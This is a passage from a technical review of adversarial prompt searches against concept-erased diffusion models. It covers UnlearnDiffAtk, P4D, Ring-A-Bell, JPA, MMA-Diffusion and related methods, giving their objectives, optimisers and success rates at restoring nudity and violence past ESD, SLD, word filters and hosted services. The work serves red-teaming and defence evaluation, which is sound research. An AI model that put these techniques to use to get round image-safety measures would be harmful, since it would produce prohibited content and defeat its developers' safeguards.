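The prior $p(c_i)$ is the probability of a description before anyone looks at the picture. Li and colleagues make it uniform, so it cancels. That leaves the likelihood $p_\theta(x\mid c_i)$, the probability that the model would generate exactly this picture from that description. Nobody can compute it directly, because it involves every possible path from noise to the picture.

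Diffusion models do offer a lower bound on its logarithm, though. After Li and colleagues drop a small term and set the weights of the steps equal, the bound is a constant minus the average denoising error

$$D_\theta(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

This is the training loss for one picture and one description. A description that fits the picture helps the denoiser to predict the noise and so lowers the error. Li and colleagues use the bound in place of the log-likelihood:

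$$p_\theta(c_i\mid x)\approx\frac{\exp\{-D_\theta(c_i)\}}{\sum_j\exp\{-D_\theta(c_j)\}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j\exp\{D_\theta(c_i)-D_\theta(c_j)\}} .$$

The last form contains only differences between errors. This matters in practice because the error depends so heavily on which noise the program draws that even thousands of samples do not estimate it precisely enough to separate the classes. The difference between two descriptions' errors varies much less when both are tested with the same noise. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog and the labels "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", a similar white breed. The errors vary widely from one noise sample to the next, while the gap between the labels' errors changes far less.

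### From classifier to attack

Zhang and colleagues reverse the roles. A classifier holds the picture fixed and picks the best description from a list. They hold a target image $x_{\text{tgt}}$ of the erased content fixed and search for the prompt $c'$ to which the erased model gives the highest probability:

$$\max_{c'}\;p_{\theta'}(c'\mid x_{\text{tgt}})\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\min_{c'}\;\sum_j\exp\{D_{\theta'}(c')-D_{\theta'}(c_j)\}.$$

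The $c_j$ are competing descriptions. The tester would have to choose them and compute a denoising error for each.

Zhang and colleagues remove them with Jensen's inequality. The exponential function is convex, so its value at the midpoint between two numbers is never more than the average of its values at those numbers. The difference $D_{\theta'}(c')-D_{\theta'}(c_j)$ is the midpoint between $2D_{\theta'}(c')$ and $-2D_{\theta'}(c_j)$. Therefore

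$$\exp\{D_{\theta'}(c')-D_{\theta'}(c_j)\}\le\tfrac12\exp\{2D_{\theta'}(c')\}+\tfrac12\exp\{-2D_{\theta'}(c_j)\}.$$

The last term does not contain $c'$, so the optimiser can ignore it. The remaining term rises and falls with $D_{\theta'}(c')$, which leaves the UnlearnDiffAtk objective:

$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_{\text{tgt},t},c',t)\right\|_2^2\right],$$

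where $z_{\text{tgt},t}$ is the noisy latent of the target image. After all this, the objective is the ordinary denoising error with the prompt as the variable. Textual inversion minimises the same error, and so does Concept Inversion when it runs through an erased model. UnlearnDiffAtk differs from them in using one target image per prompt and returning real vocabulary tokens.

### What the bound gives up

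The bound is a poor estimate of the original expression. If the learnable prompt has an error of 0.5 and a competitor has an error of 0.6, the exact term is $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90, while the bound is 1.51. If the search then lowers the prompt's error to 0.4, the exact term falls to 0.82 and the bound to 1.26. The bound moves in the same direction as the exact term, but it no longer gives the probability.

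Zhang and colleagues show that with a single competitor the best prompt is the same with or without the bound. This holds for any number of competitors, as long as they stay fixed during the search. Each term is then $\exp\{D_{\theta'}(c')\}$ times a constant, so the prompt with the lowest denoising error also has the highest probability. The competitors can therefore be dropped without the convexity step and without changing which prompt is best.

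Without competitors, the tester has no baseline for judging the error. An error of 0.4 has no meaning on its own, because some pictures are harder to denoise than others. The tester therefore cannot tell from the loss whether the erased model now associates the picture with the prompt or whether the prompt is only slightly less unhelpful for denoising than before. A detector has to check the generated picture instead.

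Two further weaknesses come from the classifier itself. A token can lower the loss by describing anything in the target image, such as the snow around a church, without bringing the church back. The uniform prior over token sequences also puts no penalty on gibberish, whereas a prior that favoured normal sentences would add a fluency term to the loss.

### A picture instead of a second model

P4D needs the reference model to predict the noise at each noise level. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the noise that the tester added to the target image as the correct answer, so its search runs one denoiser instead of two, which saves some time per prompt. The target image carries the information about the erased content, and the tester can prepare it before the search begins.

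In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues still used a reference model. They generated the target images with unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version from which the erased models were made. To find out whether the versions need to match, they repeated the attack on ESD with images from version 2.1. The success rate for nudity fell from 76.05% to 73.94%, a loss of three prompts out of 142. The rate for churches stayed at 60%, and the rate for Van Gogh's style rose from 32% to 34%. They also show two successful examples with target images from the internet.

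An outside tester may not have access to an unprotected version of a model, either because the company released only the protected version or because it trained on filtered data and never had an unprotected one. P4D would then need a substitute reference model similar enough for the noise predictions to be comparable, while UnlearnDiffAtk needs only a suitable picture.

### UnlearnDiffAtk against P4D

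Zhang and colleagues tested both losses on three protected models. In these tests, UnlearnDiffAtk put five learnable tokens before each I2P prompt, and the search ran for 40 iterations with 50 sampled noise levels. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with SLD in its strictest setting.

| Content (number of prompts) | ESD: P4D | ESD: UnlearnDiffAtk | Forget-Me-Not: P4D | Forget-Me-Not: UnlearnDiffAtk | SLD: P4D | SLD: UnlearnDiffAtk |
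|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (142) | 69.71 | 76.05 | 97.89 | 97.89 | 77.46 | 82.39 |
| Violence (756) | 80.56 | 80.82 | 85.85 | 84.13 | 62.43 | 62.57 |
| Illegal activity (727) | 85.83 | 85.01 | 88.03 | 86.66 | 81.98 | 82.81 |

UnlearnDiffAtk leads in five of the nine comparisons, P4D leads in three, and one is a tie. The differences for violence and illegal activity are all below two points. The largest lead is 6.3 points on ESD nudity, which amounts to nine prompts. If the two results came from independent samples, that gap would have a standard error of about 5 points. The two searches used the same prompts, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but this comparison alone doesn't show which search is better.

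Other tests on ESD nudity make a small advantage more believable. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of learnable tokens, and across seven settings UnlearnDiffAtk was ahead six times and level once, by an average of about 3 points. They also tried four placements:

| Position of the learnable tokens | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| After the prompt | 66.20% | 66.90% |
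| In the middle | 63.38% | 68.31% |
| Spread through the prompt | 70.42% | 73.94% |

The main figures come from the token placement with the widest gap between the two methods. Zhang and colleagues write that tokens work best before the prompt, which is true of their own method, but P4D did slightly better with its tokens spread out. The main comparison put P4D's tokens before the prompt too, where neither of its original variants places them, so it tests the two losses better than it tests the two complete methods.

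For objects erased with ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk led on all four that Zhang and colleagues tried:

| Erased object (50 prompts each) | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |

Each of these leads is two to four prompts. For Van Gogh's style on ESD, which attack did better depends on how success was scored. UnlearnDiffAtk led P4D by 32% to 30% when the classifier had to rank the style first, but P4D led by 78% to 76% when the style only had to be in the top three.

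Most of the attack success rate on ESD nudity could be reached without gradients, which matters more than the choice between the two losses. Without any attack, 20.42% of the prompts produced nudity, and random text raised this to 57.75% when Zhang and colleagues allowed 40 tries. P4D's loss added 12 percentage points to the random-text result, and UnlearnDiffAtk's added 18.

### Why the same loss did badly in the P4D paper

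Chin and colleagues had also tried the denoising error, in a baseline they called PEZ-PInv, and it did much worse than P4D. It was one of two baselines they built from PEZ. PEZ-Orig looks for the text whose CLIP embedding is closest to that of a reference picture. PEZ-PInv (short for "prompt inversion") adds noise $\eta$ to the picture's latent and optimises the prompt until the target model's prediction $\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c',t)$ matches $\eta$. If the mismatch is measured as squared error, its loss is the same as UnlearnDiffAtk's at one noise level.

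The success rates for nudity were:

| Search | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ-Orig (CLIP similarity) | 12.47% | 24.51% | 28.57% | 20.57% |
| PEZ-PInv (denoising error) | 26.59% | 22.06% | 22.32% | 12.44% |
| P4D-N (reference prediction) | 50.65% | 25.67% | 34.03% | 25.44% |

On ESD, PEZ-PInv is 24 points behind P4D-N, or about 87 prompts, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance. On SLD-Max, the gap is under 4 points.

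Chin and colleagues conclude that P4D benefits from combining information from both models, whereas PEZ-PInv uses only the protected one. The claim about PEZ-PInv is not quite right, because the unprotected model generated the reference image. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which the denoising error did at least as well as the P4D loss on ESD nudity in every setting they tried.

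The raw rates of 26.59% and 76.05% are not comparable, because Chin and colleagues had removed the prompts on which ESD already failed. The teams' rankings of the two losses are puzzling, because each team tested both and found its own more effective.

The target image is unlikely to be the cause. Both teams used images generated by unprotected Stable Diffusion from the original prompts, and Zhang and colleagues' results were only slightly worse when they switched to a different version of the model.

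The number of steps doesn't obviously explain it either. UnlearnDiffAtk's 40 iterations and 50 noise levels come to 2,000 gradient evaluations if every iteration uses every level. P4D makes 3,000 updates. Chin and colleagues do not give PEZ-PInv's number of steps or tokens, but if they used P4D's settings, PEZ-PInv had more gradient evaluations than UnlearnDiffAtk and still did badly. They also cannot have copied the number of steps and tokens from a published version of the baseline, because Wen and colleagues' prompt inversion uses CLIP similarity and avoids gradients through the diffusion model.

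The placement of the learned tokens is a more promising explanation. UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original prompt, which already describes the scene, so its five tokens only have to disturb the erasure. PEZ-PInv, as Chin and colleagues describe it, optimises a whole new prompt that must describe the unwanted content from scratch. Their random baselines showed that the original words contribute a good deal by themselves. Keeping those words also leaves less room for one loss to outperform another, since random text already succeeded on more than half of the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test.

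Placement alone can't explain the ranking, though, because P4D-N also replaces the whole prompt and did nearly twice as well as PEZ-PInv. Something must also make the denoising error harder to use when the search starts from scratch.

Noise in the gradient is a likely explanation. Suppose that for two noise samples the reference model's prediction misses the true noise by 1 in opposite directions, and that the target's prediction is 0.1 below the reference model's both times. P4D measures a gap of 0.1 each time, so both updates push the same way. With the denoising error, the gaps are 1.1 and −0.9. These also average 0.1, but the two updates push in opposite directions, so the useful signal emerges only after many samples. P4D uses one noisy latent per update, which suits its loss. If PEZ-PInv did the same, most of each update may have been noise. Averaging over 50 noise levels, as UnlearnDiffAtk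 may do at each iteration, would cut this noise to about a seventh.

Work on ordinary pictures supports the idea that this loss is hard to optimise. In *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023) started from a random prompt and minimised the same denoising error to find a readable prompt for a given picture. They report that the obvious approach, using all noise levels and a standard gradient optimiser, works poorly, partly because the prompt hardly affects the error when there is little noise. For a picture of a cabin on a snowy mountain, a prompt about two dogs playing had nearly the same error as the correct prompt up to about step 400 of 1,000. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that, when they classified pets from a single noise level, accuracy was highest near step 500.

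Mahajan and colleagues then restricted the search to steps from 500 upwards and switched to L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss. On 500 pictures, the prompts they found produced images with a CLIP similarity to the original of 0.77, against 0.72 for PEZ. On another image collection, the scores were 0.77 and 0.70. These tests used an unprotected model and harmless pictures, so they are not direct evidence about ESD, but they show that the denoising error can guide the search for a whole prompt with a suitable optimiser.

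The best available explanation is therefore that PEZ-PInv had to find a complete prompt, probably using noisy updates, many of them computed at noise levels where the prompt makes little difference. Neither team tested this explanation. Other differences may also contribute. UnlearnDiffAtk uses a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for P4D, and borrows its projection from an attack on language models.

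An experiment could separate most of these causes by running both losses on the same prompts, with and without the original words and with 1 or 50 noise levels per update. Until then, PEZ-PInv's low score is not a reason to avoid using the denoising error. A tester who uses this error to replace a whole prompt should average it over many noise samples and leave out the low-noise steps.

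## Searches guided by the text encoder alone

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk run the target model's denoiser for every update. Another family of searches uses only the text encoder. The tester picks an output embedding that should evoke the withheld content, searches for tokens whose embedding is close to it, and only then tries the resulting text on an image model. Because the search never runs the target model, the tester can use one batch of prompts on many models.

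### Why the encoder can be enough

ESD, Forget-Me-Not, UCE, SLD and negative prompts all leave the text encoder unchanged, so an unsafe prompt keeps its original embedding, and other token sequences may have similar embeddings. Hsu and colleagues suspect that these methods mostly detach the content from the words that name it. If so, the denoiser will still generate the content when other words produce a similar embedding.

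This reasoning assumes that the tester's encoder produces roughly the same embeddings as the target's, and that the denoiser still responds to embeddings near the withheld concept. The tester can't check either assumption from the search alone. When a prompt fails on the protected model, the tester should therefore also run it on an unprotected one. If it fails there too, the search has produced a bad prompt, and the failure isn't evidence that the safety measure works.

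Closeness between text embeddings is also an imperfect guide to what the picture will show. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) filled 100 sentence templates with four subjects (cat, dog, bird and person) and ran the 400 prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4. The picture embeddings clustered by subject, but the prompt embeddings did not. Prompts with different subjects can lie close together if they share a template, because the encoder represents the whole sentence. A search can therefore get near its target by matching the wording and still miss the concept.

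### Turning a concept into a direction

Ring-A-Bell, the attack by Hsu and colleagues, and JPA both build their target from pairs of texts. One text in each pair contains the concept, and the other is as similar as possible without it. If $f$ is the text encoder and the pairs are $(P_i^{+},P_i^{-})$ for $i=1,\dots,N$, the concept direction is the average difference

$$\hat c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{+})-f(P_i^{-})\right].$$

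Subtraction removes much of what the two texts share, such as the setting, and averaging reduces the quirks of individual pairs. The tester then adds a multiple $\eta$ of this direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$ and searches for a sequence $\hat P$ of real tokens whose embedding is close to the sum:

$$e^{*}=f(P)+\eta\,\hat c,\qquad \hat P=\arg\min_{P'\in V^K}\left\|f(P')-e^{*}\right\|_2^2 .$$

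Here $V^K$ is the set of all sequences of $K$ vocabulary entries. This is Ring-A-Bell's version of the objective.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and three pairs gave the differences (1.2, 0.5), (0.8, −0.4) and (1.0, −0.1). The concept raises the first number in all three pairs, and the changes in the second average to zero, so $\hat c$ is (1, 0). For a prompt at (0.5, 2) and $\eta=3$, the target is (3.5, 2), where the second number is unchanged and still describes the original scene.

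QF-Attack, an earlier method from *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023), uses such differences more crudely. It compares sentences with and without an object but keeps only the sign of each difference. A dimension counts as important to the object if the signs agree strongly enough across the pairs. With the paper's settings of ten pairs and a threshold of 0.9, all ten signs have to agree. In the example above, the first dimension would pass and the second would not. QF-Attack then changes the prompt so that its embedding moves away from the original along the important dimensions. It aims to remove the object from the picture, whereas Ring-A-Bell and JPA add a concept.

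The choice of pairs affects what the direction represents. Hsu and colleagues used 50 sentence pairs for nudity and 30 for violence, while Ma and colleagues used eight pairs of opposite words for each concept. When Hsu and colleagues varied the number of pairs for nudity, the success rate on ESD was 25.26% with 10 pairs, 24.21% with 30 and 35.79% with 50. They conclude that more pairs help, but for violence, 20 pairs did better than 30 on seven of the eight models they tested, including ESD (66% against 54%). The first 20 violence pairs were all about blood, and the last ten added firearms and robbery. Hsu and colleagues point out that Q16, the detector for this category, recognises blood very readily. A narrower direction can therefore score higher because it produces the content that the detector detects most easily.

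The multiple $\eta$ had less effect on nudity. When Hsu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5, using 38-token prompts, success on ESD varied between 24% and 32% without a trend. In Ma and colleagues' example pictures, the content becomes more prominent as the multiple grows, but their success rates stay between 59% and 67% at whole-number multiples from 1 to 6, with the lowest at 4. For violence, the multiple mattered more on some targets. Raising it from 4 to 5.5 increased Ring-A-Bell's success against negative prompts from 66% to 80%.

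### Finding the tokens

Ring-A-Bell minimises squared distance, while JPA maximises the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The difference is smaller than it looks, since for any candidate embedding $a$

$$\left\|a-e^{*}\right\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|e^{*}\|^2-2\,\|a\|\,\|e^{*}\|\cos(a,e^{*}).$$

The cosine and distance objectives can rank candidates differently only when the candidates' embeddings vary in length, because length affects the distance but not the cosine.

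The optimisers differ far more. Ring-A-Bell uses a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It starts with 200 random prompts and runs for 3,000 generations. In each generation, it scores the prompts by their distance to the target, then forms new ones by combining parts of existing prompts and replacing some tokens at random. JPA instead takes 600 gradient steps on its softmax mixture of vocabulary entries. JPA also keeps the original prompt, while Ring-A-Bell replaces it, so Ring-A-Bell's tokens have to reproduce the scene as well as the concept.

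*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the embedding of an explicit prompt written by the tester as its target, rather than a concept direction. The search starts from random tokens. In each round, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each vocabulary entry would help at each position, and shortlists the best few. It then samples complete prompts from these shortlists, computes their actual cosine similarity to the target and keeps the best one for the next round. Like AutoPrompt, it evaluates real token sequences in every round, so it avoids JPA's problem of optimising a mixture that no user could enter.

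MMP-Attack, the method of Yang, Bai and colleagues, responds to their finding about templates and subjects. Because CLIP matches pictures with captions, the search can compare a prompt's embedding $v$ with that of a picture. It looks for a suffix that maximises

$$\cos(v,v_{\text{image}})+\lambda\cos(v,v_{\text{text}}),$$

where $v_{\text{image}}$ comes from a reference picture of the desired object and $v_{\text{text}}$ from a short caption naming it. The optimiser uses the same update rule as PEZ.

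| Method | What the search aims for | Optimiser | Where the new text goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QF-Attack | Distance from the original prompt's embedding | Genetic, greedy or gradient | Five characters after the prompt |
| Ring-A-Bell | Prompt plus concept direction | Genetic | Replaces the prompt |
| JPA | Prompt plus concept direction | Gradient on a softmax mixture | Seven tokens before the prompt |
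| MMA-Diffusion | Embedding of an explicit prompt | Token swaps ranked by gradient | Replaces the prompt |
| MMP-Attack | Embeddings of a picture and a caption | Gradient with projection | Four tokens after the prompt |

Some of these methods also stop the optimiser from choosing words on a list of flagged terms.

### What Ring-A-Bell found

Hsu and colleagues tested 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P. They generated one picture per prompt with a fixed seed, and used NudeNet to detect nudity and Q16 to detect violence. Their targets included Concept Ablation, another method that fine-tunes the model's weights. They also repeated the search with PEZ in place of the genetic algorithm. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

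| Target | Nudity: original prompt | Nudity: genetic | Nudity: PEZ | Violence: original prompt | Violence: genetic | Violence: PEZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 52.63 | 93.68 | 93.68 | 60.4 | 96.4 | 65.2 |
| ESD | 12.63 | 35.79 | 11.58 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 32.0 |
| SLD-Max | 2.11 | 42.11 | 37.89 | 16.0 | 19.2 | 8.8 |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63 | 61.05 | 54.74 | 20.8 | 50.0 | 20.4 |
| SLD-Medium | 30.53 | 91.58 | 87.37 | 34.0 | 76.4 | 34.8 |
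| Negative prompt | 4.21 | 34.74 | 56.84 | 28.0 | 80.0 | 32.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 58.95 | 89.47 | 92.63 | 62.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89 | 68.42 | 74.74 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 72.4 |

With the genetic algorithm, success on ESD nudity rose from 12 prompts to 34. The unprotected row shows that nearly half of the original prompts produced no nudity even without a safety measure, and the search turned most of these into prompts that did. Ring-A-Bell therefore both strengthens the concept in the prompt and changes the wording. Dividing ESD's rate by the unprotected rate roughly separates these two effects, giving 24% for the original prompts and 38% for Ring-A-Bell's. ESD thus blocks a smaller share of the nudity the model could draw, but the increase is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

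The result for nudity is starker under the strictest SLD setting, where the number of successful prompts rose from 2 to 40. For violence under the same setting, Ring-A-Bell added only 3 points. Against ESD, it scored 54% for violence, slightly below QF-Attack's 56%, although Zhuang and colleagues had designed QF-Attack to remove content. These results need a random baseline, which Hsu and colleagues do not report.

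Adding Stable Diffusion's image filter cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate for nudity from 93.68% to 30.53% on the unprotected model and from 35.79% to 9.47% on ESD. For violence on ESD, the rate fell only from 54% to 49.2%. A search that uses only the text encoder can't optimise against a check on the finished image, so a filter that recognises the content is still useful when the prompt has defeated the erasure.

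Hsu and colleagues also report unsafe pictures from four hosted services, but this evidence is weaker because the search alone didn't produce those pictures. Three of the services blocked nearly all of the unedited nudity prompts, and the successes came after manual changes.

### The genetic algorithm against PEZ

Hsu and colleagues say that the genetic algorithm does better on the harder targets for nudity, naming ESD and the SLD settings. But negative prompts were also a hard target, with only 4.21% of the original prompts succeeding, and PEZ led there by 22 points. Its lead of 21 prompts is almost the same as the genetic algorithm's lead of 23 on ESD, where PEZ succeeded with one prompt fewer than the original text did. PEZ also led on Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not.

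The reversal must come from differences in wording that affect success against the safety measures but not on the unprotected model. It can't come from one optimiser being better suited to a particular target, since neither ran any target during its search. Each produced one prompt per test case, and the same prompts then went to every model. PEZ also found the concept, because both sets of nudity prompts succeeded equally often on the unprotected model. Hsu and colleagues don't report how close each search came to its target embedding, but the reversal shows that closeness alone can't predict success on a protected model.

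For violence, the genetic algorithm led on every model, and PEZ's results on the unprotected model explain much of this lead. Its prompts produced violence there in 65.2% of cases, hardly more than the 60.4% for the original text. PEZ had mostly failed to put the concept into the prompt, so its low rates on protected models are weak evidence about those models. The violence prompts were 77 tokens long and the nudity prompts 16, so the extra length may have caused this failure.

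Other comparisons of optimisers gave conflicting results. Zhuang and colleagues measured how far a five-character change lowered the CLIP similarity between picture and text, averaged over 20 prompts. The similarity was 0.277 without an attack, 0.203 with a genetic algorithm, 0.226 with a gradient method and 0.255 with a greedy search. When the attack targeted a particular object, the genetic and gradient methods were almost level at 0.186 and 0.189. In tests by Yang, Bai and colleagues, however, a genetic search did much worse than two methods that used gradients.

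The search budgets may account for part of this disagreement. Yang, Bai and colleagues allowed the genetic algorithm 10,000 evaluations of the text encoder, while Ring-A-Bell's settings allow about 600,000 if each generation scores 200 new prompts. A genetic algorithm improves by trial and error, so it should do much better with sixty times as many evaluations. Neither result therefore settles which optimiser is better with the same compute.

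### JPA and the random baseline

Ma and colleagues tested JPA on 142 nudity prompts from I2P and included a baseline of random characters. For Ring-A-Bell, they counted a prompt as broken if any of three configurations succeeded.

| Target | No attack | Random characters | Ring-A-Bell | JPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 10.56% | 38.03% | 53.30% | 67.16% |
| SLD-Max | 3.79% | 48.59% | 57.57% | 62.04% |
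| SLD-Strong | 13.38% | 54.23% | 69.05% | 71.83% |
| SLD-Medium | 26.76% | 75.35% | 87.65% | 90.85% |
| Negative prompt | 12.09% | 33.33% | 56.97% | 64.79% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 66.90% | 96.47% | 94.21% | 97.01% |

JPA beat random characters by 29 points on ESD and 31 on negative prompts, which is good evidence that the text encoder provides useful guidance. The gain was 13 to 18 points on SLD and less than one point on Forget-Me-Not, where Ring-A-Bell did slightly worse than random characters. For violence, random characters succeeded on 83% to 100% of prompts across SLD, negative prompts and Forget-Me-Not, so those tests leave little room for any method to do better.

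JPA also beat the searches that use the denoiser. On ESD, Ma and colleagues measured rates of 45.86% for P4D and 51.00% for UnlearnDiffAtk, although both had access to the protected model and JPA did not. This may be because P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are designed to recover the picture that the unprotected model draws for the original prompt, while JPA is designed to request more nudity than that prompt did. JPA's images would then be more likely to trigger a detector that only checks whether nudity is present. UnlearnDiffAtk also did much better on ESD in Zhang, Jia and colleagues' own test, where about twice as large a share of the prompts got through ESD without an attack. The absolute rates therefore depend on the model and detector, and JPA's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk comes from a single team's test of its own method.

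Keeping the original prompt seems to help JPA preserve the scene. Ma and colleagues compared its images with those of the unprotected model using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two collections of images differ. On ESD, JPA scored 131, so its images were closer to the unprotected model's than those of Ring-A-Bell, which scored 152. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that JPA is less effective when the starting prompts are entirely harmless. The I2P prompts already contain unsafe meaning, which makes the search easier.

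### Explicit targets and pictures as targets

Yang, Gao and colleagues tested MMA-Diffusion with 1,000 sexually explicit image captions as targets. They generated four images per prompt and counted an attack as successful if at least one image was unsafe and the prompt passed a simple word filter. The success rate, averaged over three detectors, was 83.37% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 76.73% on the medium setting of SLD.

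The first figure measures only how well the method gets around the word filter, because version 1.5 itself had no safety measure against the concept. SLD is the more informative test, and the rate against it fell to 53.37% with one picture per prompt. Yang, Gao and colleagues attribute their success against SLD to its fixed list of unsafe terms, which their prompts largely avoid.

They also tested 30 target prompts on two hosted services, with ten adversarial versions of each. At least one version succeeded for 83.33% of the targets on Midjourney and for 90% on Leonardo.Ai. These rates depend as much on having ten tries as on the prompts themselves. Only 3.96% of the individual prompts for adult content got through Midjourney's moderation and produced such a picture.

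MMP-Attack's main test uses ordinary objects and unprotected models. The prompt names one object, such as a car, and the suffix must make the model draw a different one, such as a bird, without the first. A four-token suffix did this in 81.8% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 86.4% from version 2.1. An adapted MMA-Diffusion reached 43.2% and 29.9%, and an adapted QF-Attack reached 14.2% and 5.5%.

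Those baselines differ from MMP-Attack in their optimiser as well as their objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the picture. Yang, Bai and colleagues provide better evidence by varying the text term's weight $\lambda$ in their own method. The success rate rose slightly as $\lambda$ increased to 0.1 and then fell quickly, so the picture's embedding was the better guide. This fits their observation that picture embeddings group by subject. They also show a few unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their numbers come from swapping harmless objects. A protected model may respond differently because it has been trained not to generate the concept the tester wants to recover.

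### When the encoder is a different one

Ma and colleagues call JPA universal because it still works when the tester's encoder differs from the target's. They replaced CLIP with BERT and T5, two language models trained only on text. The success rate fell from 67.17% with CLIP to 40.92% with BERT and 48.66% with T5. They do not name the target, but the CLIP figure matches their result for ESD. If that is the target, random characters already succeed on 38.03% of the 142 prompts. JPA would then succeed on about four more prompts than random characters with BERT, and about 15 more with T5. This gives the claim of universality little support for BERT and only modest support for T5.

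A different version of CLIP is a milder change. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 use separately trained CLIP encoders, and Yang, Bai and colleagues tried the suffixes found with each encoder on the other model. Success fell from 86.4% to 50.4% on version 2.1 and from 81.8% to 66.8% on version 1.4. Random suffixes succeeded in less than 1% of pictures on either model, so most of the effect carried over.

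Yang, Gao and colleagues report that prompts found with Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder succeeded 73.70% of the time on the newer SDXL, again with four pictures per prompt. They suggest that different text encoders learn similar features from similar data. That may be right, but SDXL contains version 1.5's CLIP encoder alongside a larger one, so the result does not cleanly test transfer between encoders.

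A developer can also change the encoder on purpose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this with AdvUnlearn (*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*), which alternates between searching for an adversarial prompt and training the model to resist it. They first added this training to ESD, which cut the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk from 73.24% to 43.48% but made ordinary pictures worse, raising the FID from 18.18 to 26.48. They then added a penalty for changing the model's response to harmless prompts, and found that training the text encoder gave better robustness and better pictures than training the denoiser. Other diffusion models can use the retrained encoder without further training.

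Ring-A-Bell and JPA are poorly suited to testing a model whose text encoder has been retrained for safety. If the tester uses the original CLIP encoder, the search finds tokens whose embeddings lie near the concept in that encoder, but the target model computes different embeddings for them. Switching to the retrained encoder may not help either. It was trained to map unsafe text to embeddings from which the denoiser generates harmless images, so the concept direction computed with it may no longer point to the concept. A low success rate would then mainly show that the search was aimed at the wrong embedding.

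*CE-SDWV* (2025), a paper on concept erasure, uses Ring-A-Bell as a black-box test alongside UnlearnDiffAtk. To report the robustness of a safety measure that alters the text encoder, developers need a search through the target's own denoiser, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk to evaluate theirs.

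## How large the search space is and whether size matters

Every search described so far chooses from far more possible prompts than any computer could try. The size of this search space is easy to calculate but predicts very little about whether an attack will work, although researchers often use it to explain why attacks succeed or fail.

### Counting sequences and trainable values

A free position can hold any of CLIP's 49,408 vocabulary entries, so $N$ free positions allow $49{,}408^N$ sequences. The number of values the optimiser trains grows only linearly with $N$. Each continuous token in early Stable Diffusion adds 768 values, while each softmax position in JPA adds one score per vocabulary entry.

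| Free positions | Possible sequences | Values to train: continuous tokens | Values to train: softmax mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2,304 | 148,224 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3,840 | 247,040 |
| 16 | 1.3 × 10⁷⁵ | 12,288 | 790,528 |

UnlearnDiffAtk uses three tokens for styles and objects and five for concepts such as nudity, and P4D-N uses 16. Even the three-token space is too large to search exhaustively. At one image per second, trying every sequence would take nearly four million years.

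A gradient search adjusts all 12,288 values together instead of trying every possible sequence. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of the objective for every value. Projection handles each position separately, so for 16 positions it compares 16 vectors with 49,408 embeddings, which takes about 790,000 distance calculations. P4D makes 3,000 updates, so it tries at most 3,000 of the roughly 10⁷⁵ possible sequences.

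The shortcut projects each position separately, but the best token for one position depends on the tokens around it. The search can therefore get stuck on a sequence that no single replacement improves, even though replacing two tokens together would.

### Size, density, smoothness and price

Three other quantities affect how hard a search is, and papers often conflate them with size. Density is the share of sequences that succeed. Smoothness is how reliably small improvements in the objective lead towards a success. The resources needed for each evaluation limit how many sequences the tester can try.

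The size of a search space alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a successful prompt. Suppose the vocabulary has ten words and a prompt succeeds if it contains one trigger word anywhere. Then 1 of the 10 one-word prompts succeeds, compared with 3,439 of the 10,000 four-word prompts. Random sampling therefore takes ten tries on average in the smaller space and about three in the larger one, even though the larger one has a thousand times as many prompts.

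Other rules for success give other results. The table shows the share of prompts that succeed under three of them.

| Positions | Possible prompts | Trigger word anywhere | Trigger word and neither of two spoiler words | One exact sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 19% | 15% | 1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 34% | 17% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 100 million | 57% | 11% | 0.000001% |

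Each position added to a prompt can hold a useful word or one that spoils the picture, so a larger search space can make the search easier, harder, or easier at first and then harder.

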